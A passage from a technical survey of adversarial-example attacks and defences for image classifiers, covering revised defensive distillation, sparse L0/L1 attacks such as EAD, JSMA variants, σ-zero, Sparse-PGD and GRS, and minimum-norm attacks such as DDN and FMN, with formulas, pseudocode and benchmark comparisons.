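Papernot and McDaniel, who helped design defensive distillation, accepted in *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) that attackers could evade it by transferring adversarial examples from another model or by using optimisation attacks. They attributed the success of the optimisation attacks to gradient masking, in which a defence destroys the gradients that some attacks need but doesn't remove the network's errors.

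Their revised version keeps the temperature at 1 throughout and adds an extra "outlier" class for suspicious inputs. The first network learns from ordinary labels. It then processes each training image 20 times while dropout, a technique that randomly switches off some of the network's units, remains active. If the logits vary a lot between runs, the network is uncertain about the image. Write $\sigma(x)$ for this variation and $\sigma_{\max}$ for its largest value in the training set. The second network learns from the labels

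$$k_{\text{correct}} = 1 - \alpha\,\frac{\sigma(x)}{\sigma_{\max}} \qquad\qquad k_{\text{outlier}} = \alpha\,\frac{\sigma(x)}{\sigma_{\max}}$$

with $\alpha = 0.9$, a weight unrelated to JSMA's $\alpha$. An image with half the maximum uncertainty gets 0.55 for its correct class and 0.45 for the outlier class. The hope is that the second network will put adversarial examples in the outlier class, because they lie far from the training data.

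The training loss also includes a penalty aimed at very small perturbations. As printed, the penalty has no effect on a correctly classified image, so at least one of its signs is probably wrong. The natural correction would reward a logit lead of up to 40 for the correct class. That would push the logits up again, although the penalty has a small weight and its effect is hard to predict.

Papernot and McDaniel tested the revision on MNIST with a fast gradient attack, JSMA and an optimisation attack based on Carlini and Wagner's. These attacks fooled an undefended network 90.8%, 92.2% and 96.0% of the time. The revised network either correctly labelled or flagged as outliers a large share of the fast gradient and JSMA examples with an L2 distance below 4. The optimisation attack could still evade it when the attacker set $\kappa$ between 2 and 2.5. Accuracy on unaltered digits fell from 98.41%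 to 97.28%, and the network wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of them.

Papernot and McDaniel also attacked the revised network with examples made on other models, both defended and undefended. These examples did about as well as direct attacks. If the network had merely hidden its gradients, they should have done much better, so the result is some evidence that the revision avoided the original fault. The evidence is limited because a direct attack can also do badly for other reasons, such as poorly chosen settings.

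Later surveys describe the revision much as its designers did. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) presents it as a fix for numerical instabilities, and *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* presents it as an attempt to get around gradient masking. Papernot and McDaniel called their evaluation preliminary. It covered one dataset, and anyone could already exploit the weakness they found to the optimisation attack by trying a few values of $\kappa$.

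## Later sparse attacks for the L1 and L0 distances

Carlini and Wagner published no attack for L1, and their L0 attack was slow. Researchers working on sparse attacks, which change only a small part of the input, later added an L1 attack and then looked for faster ways to keep the L0 distance small.

### An L1 penalty on the C&W loss

Chen and colleagues called their attack EAD, for "elastic-net attacks to deep neural networks". An elastic net is a penalty from statistics that mixes the L1 distance with the squared L2 distance. EAD keeps the logit margin $f$ from the C&W attacks, including the confidence $\kappa$, and minimises

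$$c \cdot f(x+\delta) + \beta\|\delta\|_1 + \|\delta\|_2^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

Here $\beta \ge 0$ is the weight of the L1 distance and is unrelated to JSMA's $\beta$. When $\beta = 0$, the objective reduces to that of the C&W L2 attack.

The L1 term favours sparse changes because its slope doesn't depend on the size of the change, so removing the last bit of a pixel's change lowers the term as much as removing the first. Squared L2 has a slope of $2\delta_i$, so once a pixel's change is small, removing the rest of it lowers the term very little.

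The two-pixel problem from the earlier sections shows the effect. The image is (0.3, 0.3) and $f = \max(2 - 3\delta_1 - 4\delta_2,\ 0)$. If $c$ is large enough, the best change for any $\beta$ up to 3 is

$$\delta = \left(\frac{12 - 4\beta}{50},\ \frac{16 + 3\beta}{50}\right)$$

| β | Best δ | L1 distance | L2 distance | Smallest c that works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.24, 0.32) | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
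| 1 | (0.16, 0.38) | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| 3 | (0, 0.50) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

As $\beta$ rises, the attack shifts more of the change to the pixel that affects the logits more. From $\beta = 3$ onwards, it does not change pixel 1 and finds the same answer as the L0 attack.

### How shrinkage produces exact zeros

The L1 distance has a corner at zero, where its slope jumps from −1 to 1. Ordinary gradient descent tends to step back and forth across the corner without landing on it, so it produces many tiny changes instead of none. EAD therefore takes each gradient step on $c \cdot f + \|\delta\|_2^2$ alone and deals with the L1 term afterwards. If the gradient step gives pixel $i$ the value $z_i$, the new value is

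$$S_\beta(z)_i = \begin{cases} \min(z_i - \beta,\ 1) & \text{if } z_i - x_i > \beta \\ x_i & \text{if } |z_i - x_i| \le \beta \\ \max(z_i + \beta,\ 0) & \text{if } z_i - x_i < -\beta \end{cases}$$

With $\beta = 0.05$, changes of 0.12, 0.03 and −0.08 become 0.07, 0 and −0.03, so the middle pixel returns to exactly its original value. A pixel stays changed only if the gradient updates are large enough to offset the shrinkage at every step.

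The minimum and maximum keep pixels between 0 and 1, so EAD doesn't need the tanh variable. EAD adds momentum to speed up the search and looks for $c$ the same way Carlini's code does, but runs 1,000 iterations per value.

EAD's printed rule shrinks each change by $\beta$ regardless of the step size, whereas the standard method shrinks it by the step size times $\beta$. This gives the L1 distance an effective weight of $\beta$ divided by the step size. The step size starts at 0.01 and decreases, so $\beta = 0.001$ acts like a weight of at least 0.1 in the objective above.

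This probably explains a result that Chen and colleagues attribute to the tanh variable. When they minimised the elastic-net objective with tanh and Adam, $\beta$ made almost no difference. On MNIST, raising it from 0 to 0.01 lowered the mean L1 distance only from 22.46 to 22.27, whereas in the shrinkage version the distance fell from 22.63 to 13.56. But in the tanh version the weight on the L1 term really was 0.01, so the term added only about 0.2 to an objective in which the squared L2 distance was already about 4. In the shrinkage version, the same setting acted like a weight of 1 or more. Tanh may still suit an L1 penalty badly, but this comparison doesn't show that it does.

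### EAD compared with the C&W L2 attack

Chen and colleagues attacked 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 100 from ImageNet, with $\beta = 0.001$. EAD can return the successful image with either the smallest elastic-net distance or the smallest L1 distance. The table gives mean distances for average targets. Every attack in the table had a 100% success rate except the iterated gradient method on ImageNet, which succeeded 77% of the time.

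| Attack | MNIST L1 | MNIST L2 | CIFAR-10 L1 | CIFAR-10 L2 | ImageNet L1 | ImageNet L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C&W L2 | 22.5 | 1.97 | 13.6 | 0.39 | 232 | 0.71 |
| Iterated gradient, L1 version | 32.9 | 2.61 | 17.5 | 0.50 | 526 | 1.61 |
| EAD, smallest elastic-net distance | 17.4 | 2.00 | 8.2 | 0.50 | 69 | 1.56 |
| EAD, smallest L1 distance | 14.1 | 2.21 | 6.1 | 0.61 | 41 | 1.60 |

EAD is the stronger attack under L1 but the weaker one under L2, especially on ImageNet. On MNIST, when it selected adversarial examples by elastic-net distance, EAD reduced the L1 distance by 23% and increased the L2 distance by less than 2%. On ImageNet, it reduced the L1 distance by 70%, but the L2 distance more than doubled, and the largest change to any value rose from about 8 intensity levels to 61.

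Chen and colleagues credit the shrinkage step for EAD's better results in the transfer test on distilled networks described above, but they ran no test that isolates the step's effect. They also compared success rates without holding distance fixed.

Chen and colleagues also argue that L1 examples complement L2 examples in adversarial training, which means training a network on adversarial examples with their correct labels. They generated 9,000 MNIST examples with each attack and retrained the network. Training on either set raised the C&W attack's mean L2 distance from 1.97 to 2.47, and training on both raised it only slightly more, to 2.51. Both attacks still succeeded every time after retraining.

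### Repairs to JSMA

Other researchers kept JSMA's greedy search and improved its choice of pixels. The original attack needs a target class, and the user must decide beforehand whether it brightens or darkens pixels. Wiyatno and Xu removed both requirements in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*.

Their attack computes $-\alpha\beta$ for every pair of pixels and every class, where, as before, $\alpha$ is the pair's effect on the class and $\beta$ its effect on all the others. It picks the pair and class with the largest value, then moves both pixels in the direction that raises the class's score if the class is wrong, or lowers it if the class is correct. It drops a pixel when the pixel reaches black or white, or when the next step would reverse an earlier one. The search ends as soon as the model gives the image any wrong label.

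On MNIST, Maximal JSMA changed 14.1 values on average, compared with 17.9 for a version of JSMA that brightened pixels, tried every target and kept the easiest. On CIFAR-10, Maximal JSMA needed more changes, averaging 19.1 compared with 15.5. Its main advantage is therefore convenience, since one run replaces nine, although each step has to score more classes. All these averages come from networks distilled at temperature 1, which behaved much like ordinary networks.

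Wiyatno and Xu also tested smaller steps, moving pixels by 0.1 at a time and by at most 0.5 in total. Maximal JSMA then changed 31.5 values per MNIST digit instead of 14.9, but the L2 distance fell from 3.04 to 1.71. JSMA's full-size jumps change fewer pixels but make each change as visible as possible.

Most surprisingly, Wiyatno and Xu's logit versions succeeded on defensively distilled networks, where Carlini and Wagner had reported that JSMA-Z, the logit version, fails. At $T = 100$, the logit versions succeeded on at least 95% of images on all three datasets, while the softmax versions stayed at 5% or below. Wiyatno and Xu set no limit on the number of changed pixels and counted the easiest target for each image, which must have helped. But the brightening logit version changed only 37.1 values on average on MNIST, well under the original limit of 112. Larger logits alone don't change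 which pixels JSMA-Z selects, so its success is easier to explain than the failure Carlini and Wagner reported.

### Weighting the classes by probability

The logit version of JSMA gives a hopeless class as much weight as the target's closest rival. Combey, Loison and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks*, fixed this by multiplying each rival's derivative by its probability:

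$$\beta_p = \sum_{k \neq t} F(x)_k\, \frac{\partial Z(x)_k}{\partial x_p}$$

The weights come from the derivative of the target's log probability:

$$\frac{\partial \log F_t}{\partial x_p} = (1 - F_t)\frac{\partial Z_t}{\partial x_p} - \sum_{k \neq t} F_k \frac{\partial Z_k}{\partial x_p}$$

If the target's logit rises and the weighted sum falls, the target's probability must rise. The original conditions don't guarantee this. Suppose the network gives the current class a probability of 0.5, the target 0.49, a third class 0.01 and a fourth almost zero. Brightening a pixel raises the target's logit at a rate of 1 and the current class's at a rate of 3, leaves the third class's unchanged, and lowers the fourth's at a rate of 5. The unweighted sum is 3 − 5 = −2, so JSMA-Z accepts the pixel. But the target's log probability changes at a rate of 0.51 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.99, so brightening the pixel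 makes the target less likely. The weighted sum is 1.5, so weighted JSMA rejects the pixel.

When the network classifies an image confidently, almost all the weight falls on the current class. Weighted JSMA then compares the target class's logit with the largest other logit, much as the C&W margin loss does.

Taylor JSMA also multiplies each derivative by how much the pixel can still increase, $1 - x_p$, so it avoids pixels that are already nearly white. The C&W L0 attack uses the same idea to choose which pixels to freeze.

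Both variants still work best with pairs of pixels, so the cost of searching pairs on large images remains.

### Why the reported speed gaps differ

Combey and colleagues report that weighted and Taylor JSMA were more than 50 times faster than the C&W L0 attack on CIFAR-10, although the C&W attack had the lower average L0 distance. Carlini and Wagner had described their attack as 2 to 10 times slower than JSMA. Combey and colleagues say that Carlini and Wagner gave a factor of 20, which is also outside that range.

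The difference arises partly because the new variants reach the target in fewer steps than JSMA. The rest probably comes from the code and settings of the L0 attack. Combey and colleagues ran the public version, which spends many optimisation steps on a last round that fails. Carlini and Wagner's faster JSMA code can't explain the difference, because it should have widened the gap they saw. Xu and colleagues earlier measured a factor of 44 between the L0 attack and ordinary JSMA on CIFAR-10, so a factor of around 50 looks more realistic for someone using the available software.

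### SparseFool, the one-pixel attack and random search

SparseFool (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2019) applies DeepFool's approach to sparse changes. It approximates the decision boundary as linear and looks for a change with a small L1 distance that crosses it. It is untargeted and needs the model's gradients. It has no fixed limit on the number of changed pixels, so it is awkward to test at a set budget. Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, warn that its performance drops drastically if its changes are cut down to fit such a limit. With 20 pixels allowed, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network still classified 17.5% of images correctly under SparseFool, but almost none under several other attacks.

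The one-pixel attack needs only the model's output probabilities, not its gradients. It uses an evolutionary search, which keeps a set of candidate changes, combines them into new ones and retains those that score best. For a colour image, each candidate is five numbers, two for the pixel's position and three for its new colour. A targeted attack scores candidates by the probability of the target class, and an untargeted attack scores them by how far the probability of the correct class falls. If each colour channel may only be 0 or 1, a 32×32 image has 1,024 × 8 = 8,192 possible one-pixel changes, few enough for a computer to try them all. With two pixels, there are about 33.5 million.

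Croce and Hein proposed two attacks for larger budgets in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, and published Sparse-RS with other colleagues three years later. Their L0-projected gradient descent, PGD₀, takes a gradient step on the whole image and then undoes all but the $k$ most useful pixel changes. CornerSearch needs only the model's outputs and tries extreme colours, but it may take thousands of queries per image. Sparse-RS also needs only outputs. It starts with $k$ random pixels, swaps some of them for others with random extreme colours, and keeps the swap only if the loss improves. The results below are all untargeted, but Sparse-RS could be used for targeted attacks with a different loss.

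Random pixel swaps can work if the attack keeps only those that improve the result. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) gives an example with 1,024 pixels, of which 50 are useful. The attacker may change 20 pixels, and at least 10 of them must be useful. Choosing 20 pixels at random would succeed at most about once in 70 million tries. Swapping one pixel at a time and keeping only the improvements takes about 300 steps on average. The calculation makes the simplifying assumption that each useful pixel helps by the same amount regardless of the others.

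### σ-zero: a smooth substitute for L0

The L0 distance gives gradient descent nothing to follow, so Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replaced it with a smooth function:

$$\hat\ell_0(\delta) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2 + \sigma}$$

With their setting of $\sigma = 0.001$, a change of 0.01 counts as 0.09, a change of 0.1 as 0.91 and a change of 0.5 as nearly 1. The slopes show how differently this penalty acts from the ones in EAD:

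| Size of change | Slope of squared L2 | Slope of L1 | Slope of the σ-zero term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 1 | 16.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.65 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1 | 0.006 |

An L0 attack needs a term that pushes small changes towards zero and hardly affects large ones. The σ-zero term does this, whereas squared L2 mostly reduces large changes.

The attack is untargeted and minimises $L(x+\delta) + \hat\ell_0(\delta)/d$, where $d$ is the number of input values, $y$ is the correct label and

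$$L(x') = \max\Big(Z(x')_y - \max_{i \neq y} Z(x')_i,\ 0\Big) + \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } C(x') = y \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The first part is the untargeted C&W margin. The added 1 makes every failed image score worse than every successful one, because the sparsity term never exceeds 1. σ-zero therefore doesn't need the trade-off constant $c$ or the search for its value.

The added 1 has no gradient, so it doesn't affect the direction of the search. In practice, the two terms seem to alternate in determining each step. While the label is correct, the margin usually has a much larger gradient than the sparsity term, which the attack divides by $d$. Once the label is wrong, the margin's gradient is zero and only the sparsity term contributes. Because the attack rescales each gradient to make its largest entry 1, even a tiny sparsity gradient then produces a full-sized step.

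```
input: image x, correct label y

δ = 0;  τ = 0.3;  η = 1;  best = none

repeat 1,000 times:
    g = gradient of L(x + δ) + smooth L0 of δ / d
    g = g / (largest absolute value in g)
    δ = δ − η · g, clipped so that x + δ stays in [0, 1]
    set every δ[i] with |δ[i]| < τ to 0
    reduce η along a cosine curve
    if the label of x + δ is not y:
        τ = τ + 0.01 · η
        if δ changes fewer values than best:  best = δ
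    else:
        τ = τ − 0.01 · η

return best
```

Like shrinkage in EAD, the threshold $\tau$ removes small changes, but it adapts during the attack. It rises while the image is adversarial, so that more changes are removed, and falls when so many have been removed that the image is no longer adversarial. When Cinà and colleagues left out the thresholding step, the smooth penalty alone left small changes on every input value.

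Suppose the search in the earlier two-pixel problem, with two classes, has reached $\delta = (0.45,\ 0.70)$, with a step size of 0.6 and a threshold of 0.3. The image is already adversarial, so only the sparsity term has a gradient. Its rescaled entries are 1 for pixel 1 and 0.27 for pixel 2, because the gradient is larger for the smaller change. The step takes the changes to −0.15 and 0.54, and the threshold sets the first to 0. The change to pixel 2 reduces the gap by 2.16, which is more than the original gap of 2, so the image is still adversarial with only one pixel changed.

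Cinà and colleagues tested 18 networks. The table gives the median number of changed values for four of them, all trained to resist adversarial examples. The fast minimum-norm attack and the Brendel and Bethge attack work for several distances, and the latter starts from an image that the network already misclassifies.

| Attack | MNIST, trained for L2 and L∞ | CIFAR-10, trained for L∞ | CIFAR-10, trained for L1 | ImageNet, trained for L∞ |
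|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseFool | 463 | 3,072 | 3,072 | – |
| EAD | 48 | 90 | 800 | 572 |
| Fast minimum-norm | 24 | 26 | 52 | 58 |
| Brendel and Bethge | 89 | 16 | 34 | 31 |
| σ-zero | 9 | 11 | 32 | 23 |

On the L1-trained network, σ-zero barely beat the Brendel and Bethge attack, but it was much faster. On the ImageNet network in the table, σ-zero took under 6 seconds per image, compared with 178 for the Brendel and Bethge attack.

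SparseFool's L0 distance of 3,072 means it changed every value in a CIFAR-10 image. A sparse attack shouldn't change that many, so the implementation or its default settings may be the cause. EAD's L0 distance of 800 is easier to explain, because EAD minimises L1 and L2, and many small changes can still add up to a small L1 distance. The optimisation method also affects how many values change. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compared two attacks with nearly the same norm and found that one usually changed more values.

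### Sparse-PGD: a separate mask

Zhong and Liu fix the number of pixels in advance and look for any wrong label within that budget. Their attack, Sparse-PGD, writes the change as $\delta = p \odot m$, where $p$ contains a proposed change for every pixel, $m$ is a mask of zeros and ones, and $\odot$ multiplies them entry by entry. The mask has at most $k$ ones. A network can't pass a useful gradient to a yes-or-no choice, so the attack keeps a continuous score $\tilde m$ for each pixel and derives the mask from it. Each iteration has four steps:

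1. Compute the gradient of the training loss with respect to $\delta$ at the current image.
2. Move each entry of $p$ a fixed amount in the direction that increases the loss, and clip it so that the pixel stays valid.
3. Raise the scores of pixels whose proposed change would increase the loss and lower the others.
4. Set the mask to 1 for the $k$ pixels with the highest scores and to 0 for the rest.

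If the mask stays the same for three iterations and the attack still hasn't succeeded, it starts again with random scores. Without this restart, small changes in the scores often leave the top $k$ pixels unchanged and the search gets stuck.

Sparse-PGD has two versions, which differ in the second step. The projected version updates the proposed changes only for pixels in the mask, so a pixel that enters the mask later starts with an old or random colour. The unprojected version updates every pixel, so new ones start with a better colour, but its updates don't match the image given to the network. Its formula also multiplies the gradient by the sigmoid of the score, which has no effect because the sigmoid is always positive and the update uses only the gradient's sign.

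Neither version is better on every network, so Zhong and Liu combine both with Sparse-RS in sparse-AutoAttack, which runs each attack for 10,000 iterations. An image counts as robust only if all three attacks fail on it. The combination is untargeted because targeted runs were weaker for the same total number of gradient computations.

The next table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when an attack can change up to 20 pixels. Robust accuracy is the percentage of images that the network still classifies correctly under attack, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

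| Network | No attack | CornerSearch | SparseFool | PGD₀ | Sparse-RS | Sparse-PGD, projected | Sparse-PGD, unprojected | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9 | 1.2 | 17.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Trained for L∞ | 87.4 | 26.7 | 52.6 | 25.2 | 6.1 | 9.0 | 15.6 | 5.3 |
| Trained for L2 | 90.6 | 34.5 | 56.3 | 22.5 | 12.7 | 9.1 | 8.5 | 7.2 |
| Trained for L1 | 80.7 | 32.3 | 65.4 | 39.8 | 25.0 | 17.9 | 18.8 | 16.9 |
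| Trained with Sparse-PGD | 84.5 | 52.1 | 81.2 | 78.0 | 36.2 | 75.9 | 75.3 | 36.2 |

Sparse-PGD did much better than the earlier gradient attacks on the first four networks. On the network trained against Sparse-PGD, every gradient attack in the table left more than 75% of images correctly classified, but random search left 36.2%. Testing that network only with gradient attacks would have overestimated its robustness by a factor of two, much as testing with JSMA overestimated the robustness of defensive distillation. The training still helped, since the network's 36.2% accuracy under the combined attack is more than twice the next best figure in the table.

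### Counting values or counting pixels

Cinà and colleagues also compared σ-zero with the fixed-budget attacks and found it stronger in 17 of 18 tests. On the L∞-trained CIFAR-10 network, with 24 changes allowed, σ-zero succeeded on 77% of images, Sparse-RS on 73%, Sparse-PGD on 66% and PGD₀ on 38%. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, however, reports that sparse-AutoAttack was stronger than σ-zero on CIFAR-10. Across nine robust networks with 20 changes allowed, σ-zero left 19–37% of images correctly classified, and sparse-AutoAttack left 5–14%.

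The two comparisons count changes differently. Cinà and colleagues count each colour channel separately, so recolouring one pixel can count as three changes. In the other comparison it counts as one, so a budget of 20 pixels allows up to 60 changed values. An attack designed to minimise the number of changed channels gains no advantage from changing all three in one pixel, so it may spread its changes over too many pixels. σ-zero and Sparse-PGD also ran for 1,000 iterations in the first comparison and 10,000 in the second. On ImageNet, with 50 pixels allowed, the gap mostly closed, and one robust network's accuracy was 6.9% under σ-zero and 7.6% under sparse-AutoAttack. Any claim that either attack is the strongest L0 attack should therefore be reported with the unit, budget and iteration count.

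### Removing pixels is easier than adding them

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* also measured how well gradients predict the effect of changing a whole pixel. A gradient describes the effect of very small changes, but L0 attacks often move a pixel from one extreme to the other. On the nine robust CIFAR-10 networks, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects of adding a pixel was only 0.10 to 0.28. On the network trained with Sparse-PGD, it was −0.29, which helps explain why gradient attacks did so badly on it.

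Predictions were often better for removing a pixel than for adding one. On four robust ImageNet networks, the rank correlation with the true effect was 0.63 to 0.65 for removals and 0.06 to 0.12 for additions. The removal score multiplies a pixel's gradient by its current change, as the C&W L0 attack does to decide which pixels to freeze. The measurements come from a different kind of search, and the removal score was also weak on several CIFAR-10 networks. The results still support Carlini and Wagner's explanation that their attack beat JSMA because a working adversarial example gives better information about which pixels matter than an image still far from the target.

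The paper uses these measurements to design an attack called Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS). Like Sparse-RS, it swaps pixels and keeps a swap only if the loss improves, but it uses gradients to choose which swaps to try. It follows the ranking for removals more closely than the ranking for additions, and sets each new pixel to the extreme colour given by the gradient's sign. It also avoids trying the same pixel again until it has accepted a swap.

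GRS came within one percentage point of sparse-AutoAttack or beat it in 17 of 18 settings, with less than half the maximum computation. It was significantly stronger in 8. When GRS accepted every suggested swap without checking the loss, the share of images still classified correctly was 9 to 29 percentage points higher. JSMA likewise changes two pixels to their extreme values based on a gradient, without checking whether the change helped.

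The main comparisons for σ-zero, Sparse-PGD and GRS leave out JSMA and the C&W L0 attack, so they don't directly show how much sparse attacks have improved on either. The GRS paper cites JSMA only as an early greedy method, and *SegPAR* (2026), which attacks models that label every pixel of an image, lists both JSMA and the C&W L0 attack among early methods. The attack most similar to JSMA in the GRS tests is GreedyPixel, which sets pixels one at a time in an order fixed by the gradient at the original image. With up to 20 pixels changed, the nine robust CIFAR-10 networks still classified 48–69% of images correctly under GreedyPixel, compared with 3–12% under GRS. JSMA recomputes its gradients after every step, so it might do better than GreedyPixel.

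Sparse attacks still get less attention than L2 and L∞ attacks. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers* that the available benchmarks don't cover robustness to sparse changes, and they include L0 and L1 in their proposed evaluation.

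## Minimum-distance attacks without a trade-off constant

The C&W L2 attack runs a full optimisation for every value of $c$ it tries, and it has to repeat the search for every image because a suitable value is hard to guess. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) found that the best $c$ for MNIST images ranged from $2^{-11}$ to $2^5$, a factor of about 65,000. Adversarially trained networks often needed higher values than ordinary ones, so a value that suits one network may not suit another.

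The C&W attack's search for a trade-off constant takes a lot of computation, even when each run can stop early. In one set of tests, the attack computed an average of 54,007 gradients on MNIST and 36,009 on CIFAR-10. Later attacks look for the closest adversarial example in a single run.

### Decoupled Direction and Norm

Searching within a fixed distance is easier than minimising the distance, because an attack can enforce a limit by pulling the image back whenever it goes too far. Rony and colleagues proposed Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), an attack that searches at an L2 distance $\epsilon$ from the original image. After every step, DDN shrinks $\epsilon$ by 5% if the current image is adversarial and increases it by 5% if not.

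```
input: image x, label y (correct label, or target label)

δ = 0;  ε = 1;  γ = 0.05;  best = none

repeat K times:
    if x + δ is adversarial:  ε = (1 − γ) · ε
    else:                     ε = (1 + γ) · ε
    g = gradient of the cross-entropy loss for y at x + δ
    g = g / ‖g‖
    untargeted:  δ = δ + α · g
    targeted:    δ = δ − α · g
    δ = ε · δ / ‖δ‖
    clip x + δ to [0, 1] and round it to 256 levels
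    if x + δ is adversarial and closer to x than best:
        best = x + δ

return best
```

The step size $\alpha$ falls from 1 to 0.01 during the run. The value of $\gamma$ is chosen so that the search can reach the smallest change an image file can store, which is one level in one value, or 1/255. Starting from $\epsilon = 1$, 100 reductions of 5% bring the radius down to 0.0059, just small enough to find such a change after rounding.

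Suppose that DDN is partway through the two-pixel problem, with the radius at 0.45 and a change of (0.36, 0.27). The target class leads by $3 \times 0.36 + 4 \times 0.27 - 2 = 0.16$, so the image is adversarial, but too much of the change is in pixel 1. The normalised gradient step always points along (0.6, 0.8). With $\alpha = 0.2$ and no rounding, the next four iterations are:

| Iteration | Radius ε | δ after rescaling | Target's lead | Adversarial? |
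|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0.450 | (0.360, 0.270) | 0.160 | yes |
| 1 | 0.428 | (0.318, 0.285) | 0.096 | yes |
| 2 | 0.406 | (0.285, 0.289) | 0.012 | yes |
| 3 | 0.386 | (0.258, 0.287) | −0.079 | no |
| 4 | 0.405 | (0.262, 0.309) | 0.022 | yes |

In the first iteration, the step leads to (0.48, 0.43), with length 0.644, and DDN scales it back to length 0.428. The third radius is below the true minimum of 0.4, so the third attempt must fail. The fourth image is slightly closer to the original than the second but has a bigger lead, because the direction has kept turning towards (0.6, 0.8). From here the attempts alternate between failure and success, and each pair of iterations multiplies the radius by $0.95 \times 1.05 = 0.9975$.

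DDN uses cross-entropy, which did badly in Carlini and Wagner's comparison of losses, but its two faults matter less in DDN. The loss can grow without limit, but DDN doesn't combine it with the distance in a single objective. The gradient may also be tiny at the original image, but DDN rescales it to length 1. Rescaling can't help if the gradient has rounded to exactly zero, so DDN could still fail on a network with very large logits, such as a defensively distilled one.

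The table gives the mean L2 distance in untargeted attacks and the time for 1,000 images on one graphics card:

| Dataset | C&W, up to 9 × 10,000 iterations | DDN, 100 iterations | DDN, 1,000 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.40 (857 s) | 1.46 (1.5 s) | 1.42 (15 s) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.154 (1,793 s) | 0.150 (4.7 s) | 0.148 (48 s) |
| ImageNet | 0.469 (127,756 s) | 0.383 (594 s) | 0.362 (5,934 s) |

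Every attack in the table succeeded on all images, except the short DDN run on ImageNet, which succeeded on 99.6%. For average targets, 100 iterations of DDN came within 2% of the C&W distance on MNIST and within 5% on CIFAR-10. When Rony and colleagues also limited C&W to 100 iterations, it reached the hardest ImageNet target for at most 81% of images, compared with 99.5% for DDN.

DDN's lead on ImageNet is less convincing than its speed. DeepFool also beat C&W there, with a mean of 0.380, although C&W had easily won Carlini and Wagner's own comparison on the same type of network. The trained networks and images may have differed, but C&W was probably not working well in this run if it lost to DeepFool.

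DDN's short runs made it practical for adversarial training. Under attacks of L2 distance up to 1.5 on MNIST, a network trained with DDN kept 87.2% accuracy, compared with 67.3% for a network from Madry and colleagues. The comparison favours DDN because Madry and colleagues had trained their network to resist L∞ changes.

### The fast minimum-norm attack

DDN works only for L2. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to L0, L1 and L∞. Its fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) also alternates between adjusting the limit $\epsilon$ and taking a normalised gradient step, but it reduces a change to the input only when the change exceeds $\epsilon$, whereas DDN rescales every change to length $\epsilon$. Constant rescaling restricts how the search can explore nearby changes, which particularly hinders sparse attacks.

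The loss $L$ is the logit margin, either targeted or untargeted. It has no lower limit, so it turns negative once the attack succeeds.

Until FMN finds its first adversarial example, it sets the limit by estimating how far away the boundary is:

$$\epsilon = \|\delta\|_p + \frac{L(x+\delta)}{\|\nabla L(x+\delta)\|_q}$$

The fraction divides the remaining gap by the fastest rate at which a change can close it. For L2 that rate is the Euclidean length of the gradient. For L∞ every pixel can move at once, so the rate is the sum of the absolute gradient entries. For L1 the best choice is to spend the whole change on the most effective pixel, so the rate is the largest entry. At the start of the two-pixel problem, the gap is 2 and the gradient entries have sizes 3 and 4:

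| Distance | Rate | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 4 | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| L2 | 5 | 2/5 = 0.4 |
| L∞ | 7 | 2/7 ≈ 0.286 |

All three estimates are exact because the boundary is straight. On a real network they are only a first guess, which FMN updates at each step. The formula doesn't apply directly to L0, which has no corresponding rate.

After the first success, FMN lowers $\epsilon$ by a fraction $\gamma$ whenever the image is adversarial and raises it by the same fraction otherwise. Unlike in DDN, $\gamma$ shrinks during the run, from 0.05 or 0.3 to 0.0001, so the swings around the boundary get smaller. To keep the perturbation within $\epsilon$, the attack scales it down for L2, clips each entry for L∞ and keeps only the $\epsilon$ largest entries for L0.

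FMN can also start from an image that the network already assigns to a wrong class, or to the target class. This can save many steps.

FMN has the most trouble with networks whose gradients are noisy or flat around ordinary images. On one robust MNIST network, its median L2 distance was 0.94, larger than DDN's 0.79, even though Pintor and colleagues chose the best settings for each image. Short runs can also fail to find an adversarial example. In a later test on four MNIST networks, FMN's average success rate for L2 was 71% with 100 iterations and 96% with 1,000.

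The name "FMN" alone no longer identifies the exact attack, because two later papers made it more flexible. *Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization* (2023) lets users choose the loss, the step-size schedule and the update rule, and *HO-FMN* (2024) starts with no limit on the distance so that the first steps can explore freely.

### Updating the penalty weight at every step

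The augmented Lagrangian attack (ALMA) keeps a weighted penalty like the one in the C&W objective, but updates the weight after every step. It comes from Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*. ALMA minimises

$$D(x+\delta,\ x) + P(h,\ \rho,\ \mu)$$

where $D$ is the distance, $h$ is positive while the attack is failing and negative once it succeeds, and $P$ is a penalty that grows with $h$. The weight $\mu$ plays the part of $c$, and $\rho$ controls how sharply the penalty bends. At each step, ALMA computes a new weight from the slope of the penalty at the current image:

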